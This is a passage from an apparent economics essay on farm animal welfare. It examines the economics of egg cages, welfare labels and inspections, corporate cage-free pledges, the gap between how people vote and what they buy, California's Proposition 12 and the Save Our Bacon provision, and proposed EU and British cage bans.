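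The law's role is harder to quantify. Cages could spread without any government action, but governments could have stopped them. In the egg example, a charge of 25 cents a dozen on eggs from caged hens would have eliminated the cage's cost advantage, while removing the feed discount would have left it unchanged. Ending subsidies to help farmed animals would therefore address a real but minor cause of industrial farming. A freer market would still favor cages because they make eggs cheaper to produce.

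## Welfare labels, certification and company pledges

Cages would still be cheaper without subsidies, but some shoppers are willing to pay more for eggs from better-housed hens if they can tell which eggs those are. Labels are meant to give them that information. Companies can also make the choice for their customers by promising to buy only cage-free eggs.

### When a label is worth paying for

In the earlier example, a shopper would pay 50 cents extra for a box of better eggs that cost 40 cents more to produce. If she fully trusts the label, the farmer recovers his 40 cents. If she suspects that one labelled box in three really comes from caged hens, the label is worth only 33 cents to her, and an honest farmer loses 7 cents a box. He recovers his extra cost only if she believes that at least 80% of labelled boxes are genuine. If inspections cost another 5 cents a box, she has to believe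 that at least 90% are.

A label therefore needs a defined standard, inspectors who check farms against it, and shoppers who recognise it. Enough of the premium also has to reach the farmer to cover the added cost. In Matthews and Sumner's study, an aviary added 24 cents to the cost of a dozen eggs. If a shop charges 60 cents more for those eggs and passes on 20, the shopper pays more than twice the added cost, but the farmer is still 4 cents short and has no reason to build the aviary.

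### What people say and what they buy

In 2017, Beth Clark and colleagues at Newcastle University combined 54 studies of what people would pay for better farm animal welfare. They found a positive effect of 0.63 standard deviations, which they called small. If the standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary, were $1 in a study, that effect would mean an average premium of 63 cents. The result shows that people put some value on welfare, but it doesn't give a price for a specific product such as eggs.

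Public support looks stronger in opinion polls. In a British poll that Compassion in World Farming (2024) commissioned, 75% called the use of cages in farming cruel and 67% were willing to pay more for cage-free eggs. The other third did not commit to paying more, though the estimated extra cost was only 6p on the weekly shop.

Purchases of higher-welfare food vary widely by product. In the first quarter of 2026, 71.3% of British eggs for human consumption were free-range and 17.4% came from enriched cages, according to official data reported by British Baker. Only about one British chicken in twenty is free-range or organic. In the United States, fewer than one hen in ten was cage-free in 2015, although shops had sold cage-free eggs for years. Ulrich Enneking of Osnabrück University of Applied Sciences tested sales of welfare-labelled pork in German shops and reported in 2019 that only about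 16% of buyers chose it.

Part of the difference between polls and purchases arises because polls ask hypothetical questions. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues compared what people said they would pay with what they actually paid in 28 studies of many kinds of goods. The median ratio of stated to real payments was 1.35, so a shopper who says she would pay 50 cents extra might really pay at most 37. That exaggeration is fairly small, but a shopper with that limit would not buy if the premium were 40 cents.

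Price explains much of the contrast between British eggs and British chicken. Free-range eggs cost a few pence more each, while a free-range chicken can cost two or three times as much as a standard one. Shoppers' choices depend partly on how prices compare on the shelf rather than on what people can afford. US shop prices for eggs fell from $5.90 to $2.50 a dozen in a year as bird flu eased, according to Agri-Pulse (2026). That drop is fourteen times the extra cost per dozen of using an aviary, and most households kept buying eggs throughout. Habit matters too, since many people pick up the same box every week without reading it.

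Many eggs also reach people unlabelled. About three in ten American eggs go to factories that break them for use in cakes, sauces and ready meals. The Humane League (2026), a campaigning charity, points out that people who eat in hospitals, universities and workplaces often have little choice of food.

These causes compound. Suppose 67 people in 100 say they would pay more, half of them do so at the real price, and people buy 60% of their eggs in labelled boxes. Higher-welfare eggs then get about 20% of the market, even though two-thirds of the public support them and nobody has lied outright. People also vote for standards that they don't pay for in shops, which economists call the vote-buy gap.

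### Labels in Europe and the United States

In *Empowering Market Regulation of Agricultural Animal Welfare Through Product Labeling*, Sullivan blames American welfare labels rather than shoppers, arguing that the labels are neither clear nor credible, so people who care about animals have no reliable way to pay for better treatment. He recommends uniform terms and verification. European labels come closer to this than American ones, and the table shows how much the schemes differ.

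| Scheme | Compulsory? | Covers | Lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU egg code | yes | eggs sold in the shell | enriched cage |
| Better Life (Netherlands) | no | meat, eggs and dairy | one star, above the legal minimum |
| German state husbandry label | yes, once it takes effect | fresh pork from German farms | legal minimum |
| "Humanely raised" (US) | no | meat and poultry | none, as each company defines the term |

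The **EU egg code** is the simplest welfare label. Since 2004, producers have had to stamp eggs with a number for the housing (0 for organic, 1 for free-range, 2 for barn and 3 for cages), followed by letters for the country and a number for the farm. Campaigners, as well as shoppers, could use the code to see which supermarkets sold eggs marked 3. They could then press those supermarkets to stop, and most German chains had stopped by about 2010.

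About 60% of the EU's hens are now cage-free, which partly supports Sullivan. But the other 40% are still in cages after two decades of clear, compulsory labels, so better information alone has not been enough. The code also describes hens' housing rather than their welfare. A barn egg can come from a house stocked at over twice the density that the European Food Safety Authority's panel recommended. When governments order flocks indoors because of bird flu, EU rules since 2023 let farmers keep selling the eggs as free-range while the order lasts.

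The Dutch **Better Life** (Beter Leven) label has three grades. One star requires modest improvements, two stars usually require access to the outdoors, and three stars are close to organic. The grades let farmers improve in steps and give shops a middle option between the cheapest meat and organic meat. By the end of 2023, the Dutch supermarket chains had moved their own-brand fresh chicken to at least one star. The chains did this by adopting the label as a ready-made standard and removing the alternative, rather than by relying on shoppers to choose starred packs.

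**Germany's state label**, created by a 2023 law, has five grades for fresh pork, from the legal minimum to organic. The second grade requires 12.5% more space than the legal minimum, or about 0.84 square metres instead of 0.75 for a pig of up to 110 kg. The label was to become compulsory in August 2025, but the government postponed it to March 2026 and then moved to postpone it again. Meanwhile, shoppers have relied on a similar label that retailers introduced in 2019.

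The German grades cover only the months in which farmers fatten the pig, so a pack can carry a good grade even if the pig's mother gave birth in a farrowing crate. The label is voluntary for foreign producers, so German farmers face more scrutiny than their foreign competitors.

In the United States, companies need approval from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) before they sell meat as "humanely raised". The USDA has no standard for the term. Companies submit their own definition with supporting documents, and officials approve the label without visiting the farm. In 2024 the USDA recommended independent certification but did not require it.

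Paperwork checks like these have limits. In 2023 the Animal Welfare Institute, a campaigning charity, reported that the USDA could not produce any application for about half of the nearly 100 claims the charity had asked about. The USDA also relies on paperwork to approve the claim "raised without antibiotics", but when it tested cattle sold under that claim, it found antibiotic residues in about 20% of the samples.

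### When inspections fail

Inspections on farms are better than paper checks, but farmers still have a reason to cheat if visits are rare. In the egg example, someone who puts caged eggs in cage-free boxes saves 40 cents a box, or $400,000 on a million boxes. In 2010 a British court jailed an egg dealer, Keith Owen, for three years for passing off about 100 million eggs, many of them from caged hens, as free-range or organic. In 2013 German prosecutors investigated around 200 farms on suspicion of putting more hens in free-range and organic houses than the rules allowed.

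Honest farms can also fall below the standard between visits. An inspector who visits a broiler shed once a year sees only one of about seven batches, and if the chicks are a week old that day, they still have plenty of room. The inspector would learn much more from slaughterhouse records of leg burns and deaths, which cover every batch.

The best-known recent dispute concerns RSPCA Assured, the British charity's certification scheme. In 2024 a campaign group, Animal Rising, published film from dozens of the scheme's farms and alleged hundreds of breaches of law or welfare rules. The RSPCA commissioned an outside review, which included unannounced visits to more than 200 farms and concluded that the scheme was operating effectively. The two results are compatible, because activists look for the worst cases. The unannounced visits are better evidence of how common failures are. But RSPCA Assured,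 like most certifiers, depends on fees from the businesses it certifies, so it loses income when it expels members.

Government inspectors would not have that conflict of interest, but they are not always thorough. Sullivan cites an official finding that the USDA enforced the humane slaughter law inadequately and inconsistently.

### Companies that choose for their customers

A pledge to use only cage-free eggs avoids several of these problems. A restaurant chain, unlike a diner, can read its suppliers' contracts, and the chain spreads the extra cost over every meal. Campaigners need to persuade a few hundred buyers rather than millions of shoppers. According to the Open Wing Alliance (2026), a coalition of animal charities, more than 2,750 companies have made such pledges.

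Compassion in World Farming's EggTrack survey tracks the largest companies' progress towards cage-free eggs. Food Ingredients First's *EU Livestock Strategy revives cage-free farming push as Brussels targets protein security* reports that in the 2025 edition the average company had moved 79% of its eggs to cage-free, up from 64% in 2023. Foodservice Footprint's *Egg challenge not quite cracked* gives 85%, up from 75%. The 79% figure probably covers only companies with worldwide pledges, because Compassion in World Farming lists 64% for that group in 2023 and 75% for all pledges.

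The averages are probably too high. They rely on companies' own statements, and in 2023 they left out companies that reported nothing. Companies reported on roughly 72% of the pledges that year. If the companies behind the rest had switched no eggs, the average would have been 54% instead of 75%.

The record on deadlines is worse. Companies had met 48% of the 415 pledges due in 2025. Among all 852 pledges in the survey, companies had postponed 61, removed the deadline from 29 and withdrawn 50. Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* reports that Kroger, a large American grocery chain, missed its 2025 deadline. The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) lists the food makers Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods among those that dropped their policies, and reports that Hershey, Danone and Campbell's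 had finished the switch to cage-free eggs.

A post by Betts reports that companies have met 92% of the pledges due in 2024 or earlier. This figure and the 48% can both be true, because many of the biggest and slowest companies had chosen 2025 deadlines, and companies with earlier deadlines have had longer to catch up. A commenter on the post objected that the 92% counts companies rather than hens. If nine small hotels keep their promises and one supermarket chain doesn't, the success rate is 90%, but most of the hens may still be in cages.

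Counts of hens avoid this problem. The Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics* puts the cage-free share of the US laying flock at about 48% in May 2026. USDA's *Chickens and Eggs* (2026) counted 312 million hens laying table eggs at the start of June, so about 150 million were cage-free. In 2015, fewer than one in ten hens were cage-free.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funds cage-free campaigns, acknowledges that some of the American progress toward cage-free eggs may be mainly due to laws in seven states against selling eggs from caged hens, rather than company pledges. Pledges and laws also reinforced each other, because companies that had already promised to change had less reason to fight a law that would bind their rivals.

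Cage-free housing may outlast companies' pledges. At a trade show in Atlanta, almost all the makers of hen housing told Open Philanthropy that they had stopped selling new cages in North America and Europe. A farmer who has just borrowed millions for an aviary will not put the cages back because one customer withdraws a pledge. However, some aviaries have doors on each level that farmers can shut, turning them back into cages, and Compassion in World Farming asks companies to rule these systems out in writing.

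### Why chickens raised for meat lag behind

Pledges on meat chickens have achieved far less. FarmingUK's *Global food giants lag behind on animal welfare commitments, report warns* describes a benchmark of 149 food companies that found substantial progress at fewer than 5% of those that had signed the Better Chicken Commitment. It also found that 69% of the companies that use eggs had pledged to go cage-free and 18% had finished.

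An egg pledge requires one change, whereas Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* lists five for the chicken pledge: more space, better-equipped sheds, less painful slaughter, slower-growing breeds and independent checks. Even the egg pledges took the leading American restaurants and convenience stores an average of about six and a half years to fulfil.

Cost probably matters more than the number of requirements. A director of a British free-range egg company told British Baker that a 20% premium on eggs might raise the cost of making a cake by a low single-digit percentage. Her company sells such eggs, but the arithmetic is sound, since the cake's cost rises by 2% if eggs make up a tenth of it. Chicken is a fried-chicken chain's main product. If it makes up 30% of the chain's costs and a Commitment bird costs 18% more, as ADAS estimates, total costs rise by about 5%. That could eliminate most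 of the chain's profit unless it raises prices.

KFC and Nando's have left the Commitment for the Sustainable Chicken Forum, an industry plan that does not require slower-growing breeds. The forum argues that focusing on breed ignores the effects on the rest of the supply chain. Slower-growing birds cost more to raise, but lameness is closely tied to fast growth, so a plan that keeps the fastest-growing breeds gives up one of the most valuable parts of the pledge.

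### Selling welfare without the meat

Labels and egg pledges leave out people who don't eat eggs. The separate market that Lusk proposed in 2011 would let them pay too. Farmers would earn "animal well-being units" and sell them separately from the food:

Units = number of animals × welfare score × adjustment factor

The score runs from 0, for the lowest standard buyers are willing to reward, to 1, for the best possible conditions. An auditor visits the farm and enters details such as feed, space and nests into a model that weights each by its importance. The adjustment factor covers anything else buyers care about. For example, they could set it at 0 for any farm with cages, so that such a farm would earn no units however good its feed. Lusk illustrates the formula with three hypothetical egg farms.

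| Farm | Hens | Score | Adjustment | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.44 | 1 | 440 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 6,256 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 1,080 |

Farms 2 and 3 lose some units because they have too few workers per hen. All three would offer their units on an electronic exchange, where anyone could bid. In Lusk's example, a seller accepts a bid of 40 cents for 750 units and receives $300. The buyer gets no eggs, and the farmer still sells his eggs in the usual way.

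The scheme has advantages over a ban on cages. It pays for results, so a farmer who finds a cheaper way to keep hens well profits. It also gives farms above the legal minimum a reason to keep improving.

The formula has weaknesses too. Farm 3 gives some of its hens limited food, yet it earns more units than a farm with 1,000 hens in perfect conditions would, because it is bigger. Lusk expects the market to increase the number of animals slightly. Whether that is good depends on whether their lives are worth living, so where buyers set the zero matters a great deal. Farm 2 might also have treated its hens well without the buyers' money, in which case the money changes nothing for them.

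The weights are also open to dispute. The model Lusk uses for hens gives feed a weight of 25, space 21 and nests 16. If only those three items counted and the worst possible farm scored 0, hens with full feed, half the ideal space and no nest would score 0.57. The Welfare Footprint Institute, which rates the frustration of having no nest as disabling, would presumably score them much lower.

Nobody has set up Lusk's market, probably in part because of its likely price. Keeping a hen that lays 300 eggs a year in an aviary costs about $6 a year more than keeping her in a cage. If the farmer earned 0.8 of a unit for moving her out of a cage and got no premium for her eggs, he would need about $7.60 a unit to cover this. Each buyer would also be paying for a benefit that everyone else gets free. Animal charities are the most obvious buyers, but campaigning for company pledges has been a cheaper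 option for them. In 2019 Saulius Šimčikas of the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that these campaigns affected between 9 and 120 years of chicken life per dollar. Even if that is several times too high, a charity achieves more per dollar by getting supermarkets to pay for aviaries than by funding them directly.

Something similar exists on a small scale. According to the Open Wing Alliance, Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs shops in airports and stations, reports meeting its cage-free pledge in Asia with 62% cage-free eggs and 38% cage-free credits. The credits let a company support cage-free farming when its own shops can't easily get cage-free eggs. Unlike Lusk's units, they depend on a yes-or-no standard, and companies buy them to fulfil a promise about the eggs they use.

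### Hens that labels and pledges miss

Eggs lose the code printed on their shells when a factory breaks them. The catering company Sodexo has reached 99% cage-free for whole eggs in the UK and Ireland, but only 59% for liquid, dried and other processed egg. According to USDA (2026), 38% of the eggs that US factories broke in the five weeks to 2 May 2026 were cage-free, ten percentage points below the cage-free share of the flock. Puratos, which supplies bakeries around the world, promised to be fully cage-free by 2025 but reached 35%. It blamed bird flu, local shortages and customers who were unwilling to pay the extra cost.

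Imports are another gap. Animal Policy International's *EU Egg Imports* (2026) estimates that nine in ten eggs and egg products imported into the EU come from caged hens, and that the value of these imports rose from about €40 million in 2021 to €336 million in 2025. More than nine million hens supply the imports, almost a quarter of them for liquid or dried egg. The EU's own flock is far larger, at over 360 million hens, but the growth in imports shows that foreign farms can fill part of the market that European farmers leave.

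Pledges have less effect outside Europe and North America. In Thailand, the five companies that reported figures for EggTrack averaged 41.3% cage-free, while the supermarket chain Lotus's withdrew its pledge, according to MGR Online's *EGGTRACK 2025*. The same report estimates that 117 of the pledges in the survey benefit over 160 million hens a year. That is about one in forty of the world's more than 6.5 billion laying hens. Pledges have so far done little for most meat chickens, and few cover farmed fish.

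In Wicked Leeks' *Cracking progress on cage-free eggs while others fall fowl of commitments*, Tracey Jones of Compassion in World Farming argues that legislation is essential because cheaper rivals can undercut companies that keep their pledges. Her organisation campaigns for such laws, but the 50 withdrawn pledges support her argument. A company that drops a pledge usually risks some bad publicity but no fine, and it can immediately resume buying eggs from caged hens.

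## Laws that set welfare standards for a whole market

Unlike a pledge, a law binds a company and all its competitors. In 2018 about 63% of California's voters backed Proposition 12, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion column *China-backed Big Pork wants to override 63% of California voters*. The measure bans the sale of eggs, pork and veal from closely confined animals. Yet only about 15% of the eggs sold in the state's shops that year were cage-free. Lusk's *Why don't people vote like they shop* describes the same pattern in 2008, when 63% of California's voters backed a ban on small cages for hens while 90–95% of the eggs Californians bought came from such cages.

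### Why people vote against what they buy

In *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025) found that the difference between votes and purchases across California in 2018 averaged 47 percentage points. Economists have offered three main explanations. Shoppers may be leaving others to pay for better housing, may not know what they are buying, or may vote yes because a single vote seems to cost nothing.

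Vukina and colleagues favour the first explanation, free-riding. In their model, a shopper minds every dozen caged eggs that anyone buys. Suppose each dozen bothers her as much as losing 1 cent, and cage-free eggs cost $1.37 more, the average difference in California that year. If she switches, she pays $1.37 to avoid 1 cent of annoyance, so she buys caged eggs. A ban would also cost her $1.37, but it would stop everyone else from buying caged eggs too. With 1,000 other buyers, it would spare her $10.01 of annoyance, so she votes for it. In general:

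- She buys cage-free eggs if λ > d.
- She votes for a ban if λ × (1 + N) > d.

Here λ is how much each dozen bothers her, d is the price difference, and N is the number of other people who buy caged eggs.

The model implausibly implies that, in a state with millions of egg buyers, anyone who minded other people's purchases even slightly would gain thousands of dollars' worth of relief from a ban, so only people who didn't care at all would vote no. Real concern probably levels off as the numbers grow. In Lusk and Norwood's auction, the median bid for moving 1,000 hens out of cages was just $2, and Carlsson and colleagues couldn't show from their Swedish survey that people minded what others bought.

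To test the model, Vukina and colleagues matched votes in 18,837 precincts with sales records from 877 shops. As they predicted, the gap between votes and purchases was wider where cage-free eggs carried a larger premium and narrower where more voters belonged to right-leaning parties. But both patterns could occur without free-riding, because a high premium deters shoppers whatever their reasons for voting, and conservative precincts were less likely to vote yes. If free-riding explains the gap, the gap should also grow with the number of people a vote covers, but data from a single statewide vote cannot test this.

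Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) varied the size of the voting group in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*. In *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, Lusk describes the procedure. People first chose between a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper one made with eggs from caged hens, a snack with no animal products, and nothing. They then voted, in groups of about five or fifty, on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for their group. If the ban passed, they chose again from the remaining options.

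About 80% of those who had picked the caged-egg snack voted to ban it, so the gap between votes and purchases can't be explained only by vegans who vote but don't buy eggs. The gap was also larger in the small groups than in the large ones, whereas free-riding would have the opposite effect.

The result also counts against the idea that people vote yes because their vote is unlikely to decide the outcome. If the other four members of a group of five are each equally likely to vote yes or no, the fifth person's vote is decisive 37.5% of the time. In a group of 51, the chance is about 11%. People in large groups could therefore vote yes with less risk of having to live with the outcome, but the gap was smaller in those groups. However, 11% is still far higher than the negligible chance that one Californian will decide a state election, so the experiment is only weak evidence about real ballots.

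Shoppers' ignorance has somewhat more support as an explanation. The gap between votes and purchases shrank when Paul and colleagues made it clearer which cookies contained caged eggs, but the vote for a ban was still 15 to 20 points higher than the market share of cage-free snacks. Lusk (2010), in *The effect of proposition 2 on the demand for eggs in California*, studied shop sales in San Francisco and Oakland before the 2008 vote. Demand for cage-free and organic eggs rose as newspapers published more articles on the measure, as one would expect if some shoppers had not known how farmers kept hens.

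Some people prefer the state to act. In *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money*, Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk (2019) asked over 3,500 people whether they would support hypothetical causes with a donation, with government action or with both. Most chose a combination. *Putting Your Money Where Your Political Mouth Is*, a summary from the agricultural economists' association AAEA, reports that 10–25% approved of government action but would not donate. People promise hypothetical donations more readily than real ones, so the true share is probably higher.

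Prices may be a simpler explanation for part of the gap. A Californian who eats 25 dozen eggs a year would have paid about $34 more a year for cage-free eggs at 2018 shop prices. In Matthews and Sumner's study, an aviary added only 24 cents a dozen to the cost of production, or $6 a year. Someone who expects a ban to bring the premium down towards that cost can sensibly vote for the ban and still refuse to pay the premium in the shop. This cannot explain the cookie experiment, where the price difference was shown throughout.

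Farmers have a reasonable complaint about these laws, whatever explains the gap between how people vote and what they buy. The economist Glynn Tonsor calls the laws an "unfunded mandate" because voters demand standards that they haven't been willing to pay for as shoppers. In the cookie experiment, between 22% and 43% of those who had bought a cookie stopped buying after the ban, though most households would find eggs harder to give up.

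### Rules on farms and rules on sales

Britain's ban on sow stalls left shops free to sell pork from foreign farms that used them. A rule on sales avoids this because it applies to the product, wherever it was made. If no shop may sell eggs from caged hens, a foreign farmer who uses cages gains nothing there by charging less.

California has set standards both for farms in the state and for products sold there. Its 2008 measure covered only farms inside the state, whose owners then faced competition from cheaper eggs produced elsewhere. In 2010 the legislature extended the standard to all shell eggs sold in California, starting in 2015. Proposition 12 covered sales from the start.

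A sales rule still lets farmers use cages for food they sell elsewhere. Suppose a tenth of the country's sows already have enough room, and one state eats a tenth of the country's pork. Packers can send pork from those sows' offspring to that state and the rest to other states, and no sow gains any space. The rule changes conditions only if the state buys more than the farms that already comply can supply. It also requires records, since an inspector can't tell from the meat how the pig's mother lived.

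Countries that restrict imports may also have to defend the restrictions under trade law. In 2014 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges accepted that the EU could ban seal products to protect public morals, although they faulted some of the ban's exceptions. A country could defend a rule on eggs in the same way if the rule treated domestic and foreign farms alike.

| Law or plan | Animals | Covers imports? | Timing |
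|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 12, California | hens, breeding sows, veal calves | yes | in force |
| Question 3, Massachusetts | hens, breeding sows, veal calves | yes | in force |
| Leaked EU draft | laying hens | yes, with comparable standards | existing cages gone by about 2040 |
| British proposal | laying hens | no | existing cages gone by January 2032 |

### Proposition 12 in force

Proposition 12 requires 24 square feet (2.2 m²) for each breeding sow, nearly twice the area of a gestation crate and close to the EU's 2.25 m² for a sow in a group. *Remove Section 12006 and Rep. Gosar's Amendment # 16 from Farm Bill*, a campaign page, quotes the further requirement that she be able to lie down, stand up, stretch her limbs and turn round freely. Shops may not sell pork from the offspring of a sow whose housing fell short of these standards, wherever the farm is. The rule covers uncooked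 cuts such as chops and bacon, but not sausages, minced pork or ready meals. Proposition 12 also requires hens to be cage-free.

Massachusetts voters had passed a similar measure, Question 3, in 2016 with about 78% of the vote. It also covers sales, but it requires that a sow have room to turn round rather than a fixed area.

The National Pork Producers Council and the American Farm Bureau Federation challenged Proposition 12 in court. The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have long held that this power also limits what states may do to that trade. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork but raise very few pigs, so the cost of complying would fall almost entirely on farmers elsewhere.

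The Supreme Court rejected the challenge in May 2023. The justices agreed that a state law isn't invalid merely because it affects farms in other states, and California's law held the state's own farmers to the same standard. They split five to four over whether the producers had shown enough of a burden on trade for the case to continue. The industry brought another challenge in 2025, and the court declined to hear it.

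### What happened to prices and farms

Bryan Humphreys, head of the National Pork Producers Council, told Bruce Cochrane (2026), who reports for a programme made on behalf of pork producers, that loins and ribs cost 20–30% more in California than in the rest of the country. Early measurements broadly support him. In 2024 Hannah Hawkins and two colleagues at the US Department of Agriculture used shop sales records to estimate that the cuts covered by Proposition 12 had become about 20% more expensive on average, and loins about 41%. The data covered the first months of enforcement, when few farms had converted, so the effect may have changed since. Economists at the University of California, Davis, had predicted a rise of about 8%.

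Better housing accounts for only a small part of such an increase. In the Supreme Court case, the producers put the added cost at about 9%, or $13 a pig. If a pig yields 90 kg of pork and only half of it is sold in California as cuts covered by the rule, recovering the full cost from those cuts adds 29 cents per kilogram, or 13 cents a pound. That is about 3% of the price of a loin that sells for $4 a pound. The rest of the increase probably came from scarce supply, the cost of certifying the meat and keeping it separate, and higher margins for packers and shops. Scarcity should ease as more farms convert.

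Russ Kremer, a Missouri hog farmer, claims in KRCU's *MO Farmer Says 'Save Our Bacon Act' Threatens Emerging Pork Markets* that the share of farms that qualify under California's law has risen from 8% or 9% to 40%. He manages a network of farmers that benefits from the law, and the share of farms doesn't show how many sows have more room. But if about 9% of pork qualified before and California eats 13%, the pork that already qualified could not have met the state's usual demand, so some farms must have converted unless Californians cut back sharply on pork.

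Another Missouri hog farmer, Joe Maxwell, receives about 5% more for hogs he sells in California, according to Moynihan (2026), in *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’*. That premium would not cover the industry's estimated 9% increase in costs, so farms like his either comply for less than the estimate or lose money on these sales. Maxwell wants to keep the market, which suggests that he complies for less.

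### The Save Our Bacon provision

Since the Supreme Court left the matter to Congress, pork producers asked Congress to override the state laws. The House of Representatives passed a farm bill on 30 April 2026 with a provision, known as Save Our Bacon, that would stop states from applying their housing standards to meat from other states. A state could still regulate its own farms, so California's pork rule would work much like Britain's sow-stall ban, which covers domestic farms but not imports.

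The Senate Agriculture Committee left the provision out of the version it approved on 16 September, but Vet Times (2026) notes that senators could still add it on the floor. The question was still open on 30 November, when Republicans had less than three weeks to pass a bill before the holiday break and Democrats were due to take control of both chambers in January. The bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Moynihan reports that the main obstacle there was a dispute over who pays for food aid.

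Supporters of the provision argue that farmers in Iowa should not have to follow rules made by voters in California. Humphreys adds that Canadian and Mexican exporters have to comply too. If several states set different standards, a packer could have to keep several supplies of pork separate, which is a real cost. But the provision sets no national housing standard to replace the state laws, and federal law has none, so the "level playing field" its backers promise would have no minimum standard for housing.

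Vets disagree about the provision. The American Veterinary Medical Association supports it because the association considers California's requirements "not scientifically based" and wants vets to have more flexibility. More than 700 veterinary professionals signed a letter opposing the provision. The association is right that no experiment shows that 24 square feet is the right area, but European Food Safety Authority scientists found that a sow cannot explore in a crate.

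Farmers who have already converted have the strongest fairness complaint against repeal. A farmer might borrow $500,000 to convert housing for 500 sows, which produce 12,500 pigs a year. If hogs sell for $200 and California buyers pay 5% more, he earns an extra $125,000 a year, enough to repay the loan in four years, ignoring interest and running costs. If Congress cancels the rule after two years, he still owes half the money and has to compete with farmers who kept their crates. Kremer says that some of the Missouri farmers who expanded to serve this market are in their twenties. Repeal would also make other farmers slower to invest the next time a state passes a welfare law.

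### Europe's delayed promise

In the EU, campaigners used a citizens' initiative, which the European Commission must consider once a million people have signed it. About 1.4 million people signed End the Cage Age, and in June 2021 the Commission promised to propose a ban on cages by the end of 2023. The ban would have covered hens, several other kinds of bird, sows, calves and rabbits.

The Commission never published the proposal. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Οι πολίτες αποκτούν λόγο και η Κομισιόν υποχρεώσεις* (2026), a Greek news article, reports, citing the Financial Times, that the Commission abandoned the plan in September 2023. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, was seeking re-election, and a draft assessment predicted that the ban would raise the farming industry's costs by about 15%.

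The organisers sued, and on 25 November 2026 they won the main part of their case. According to the General Court of the European Union's *European citizens' initiative 'End the Cage Age'* (2026), the Commission must give citizens a new timeline as long as it still intends to act. The judgment sets no deadline for proposing a law, and the Commission could in theory avoid giving a timeline by formally withdrawing its promise.

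By then, a draft law on hens had leaked. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* reports that new and refurbished egg farms would have to be cage-free within a year of the law taking effect, while existing farms would have twelve years. After five years, the draft would also end the routine killing of male chicks, and it would hold imports to comparable standards. The Commission was due to present the plan on 9 December 2026, and Parliament and the member governments would then have to agree on it. A proposal on pigs was due in 2027, but proposals on rabbits, calves, quail, ducks and geese still had no date.

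The draft estimates the extra cost at 0.3 euro cents an egg, including 0.1 cent for the rule on male chicks. The remaining 0.2 cents seems very low for a change of housing, but it may be an average over all eggs. Only 34.5% of EU hens were in cages in 2025, so the same total cost spread over just their eggs would be about 0.6 cents an egg, or 7 cents a dozen.

Egg producers instead emphasize the investment required. Infobae's *Adiós a las gallinas enjauladas* (2026) gives the industry's estimate of at least €10 billion for the whole EU, and an estimate of €2.3 billion for Spain from an independent 2024 study by CEU Cardenal Herrera University. The EU figure is about €74 for each of the 135 million caged hens. Farmers would have to spend some of that anyway, because cages wear out. The Spanish industry accepts the end of cages but wants more than twelve years to make the change, and compensation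 beyond the EU's usual farm payments.

Campaigners call twelve years "far too long". According to Mediafax's *Sfârșitul creșterii animalelor în cuști*, the campaign group Eurogroup for Animals argues that egg farms can convert in five years with dedicated funding. Many of today's cages probably date from around 2012, when the EU banned battery cages. These would be about 28 years old in 2040, so their owners have a weak case for waiting that long. Farmers who bought cages recently have a stronger case, and lawmakers could protect them by setting each farm's deadline by the age of its equipment.

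Farmers' support also depends on imports. Compassion in World Farming commissioned a poll in which 82% of the farmers surveyed said they would back a move to cage-free farming if they received enough public money and the EU restricted lower-welfare imports. A member of the European Parliament cited the poll in The Brussels Times' *From citizens' initiative to courtroom*. The result does not show how many farmers would support the move without those conditions.

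### Britain's proposed 2032 deadline

The British government has proposed banning new enriched cages from January 2027 and all remaining ones by January 2032. About 39,000 people and organisations responded to its consultation, and ministers expected to announce a decision before the end of 2026.

FarmingUK's *British egg farmers face cheaper import threat under proposed cage ban* (2026) reports a warning from the Animal Welfare Committee, which advises the government, that foreign farms could undercut British ones if the ban applied only to domestic production. The National Farmers' Union opposed the plan for the same reason. Free-range producers estimate that barn eggs cost 5p to 8p more per dozen to produce than caged eggs. Caged hens in Britain lay about 1.5 billion eggs a year, so replacing all of these with barn eggs would add roughly £6 million to £10 million to annual production costs,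 or 9p to 15p per resident a year.

Eight pence a dozen is trivial for shoppers, but it can be enough to make a food manufacturer change suppliers. Supermarkets sell 64% of Britain's eggs, mostly in boxes labelled with the country of origin and type of housing. Another 20% go to caterers and 16% into processed products, where buyers usually can't see either. If ministers ban cages on farms but allow imports from caged hens, British farmers are most likely to lose sales in that 36% of the market.

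## What the animals' losses are worth in money

A barn egg costs a British farmer roughly half a penny more to produce than a caged one. Ministers weighing a ban on cages can easily include that cost in a cost-benefit analysis, but they have no agreed figure for what the hens gain. To value that gain, economists can ask what people would pay for hens to live better, or estimate how much the hens' own lives improve and convert that into money. The second method usually gives much larger but much less certain figures.

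### What people would pay

The Dutch competition authority used the first method when it found that shoppers valued the Chicken of Tomorrow at 82 cents a kilogram, less than its extra cost. The method requires no guesses about what a chicken feels. Norwood, Lusk's co-author, still has some sympathy for it. In an interview for Sentient Media's *Meet the Economists Trying to Put a Price on Animal Suffering*, he says most people don't care that much about farm animals, so he would not claim that the free market has handled their welfare well or badly.

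This dollar value depends on the people paying rather than on the hens. If 1,000 people with the same spread of bids as in Lusk and Norwood's auction would pay $57,000 to move 1,000 hens out of cages, 2,000 such people would pay $114,000 for the same benefit to the hens.

Many people also pay extra for meat from small family farms, though animals are not consistently better off there. In other cases nobody pays for the benefit to animals at all. American officials put out vaccine baits to stop wild animals spreading rabies, and economists who assess the programme count the benefits to people, pets and livestock, but not to the foxes and raccoons that avoid a miserable death.

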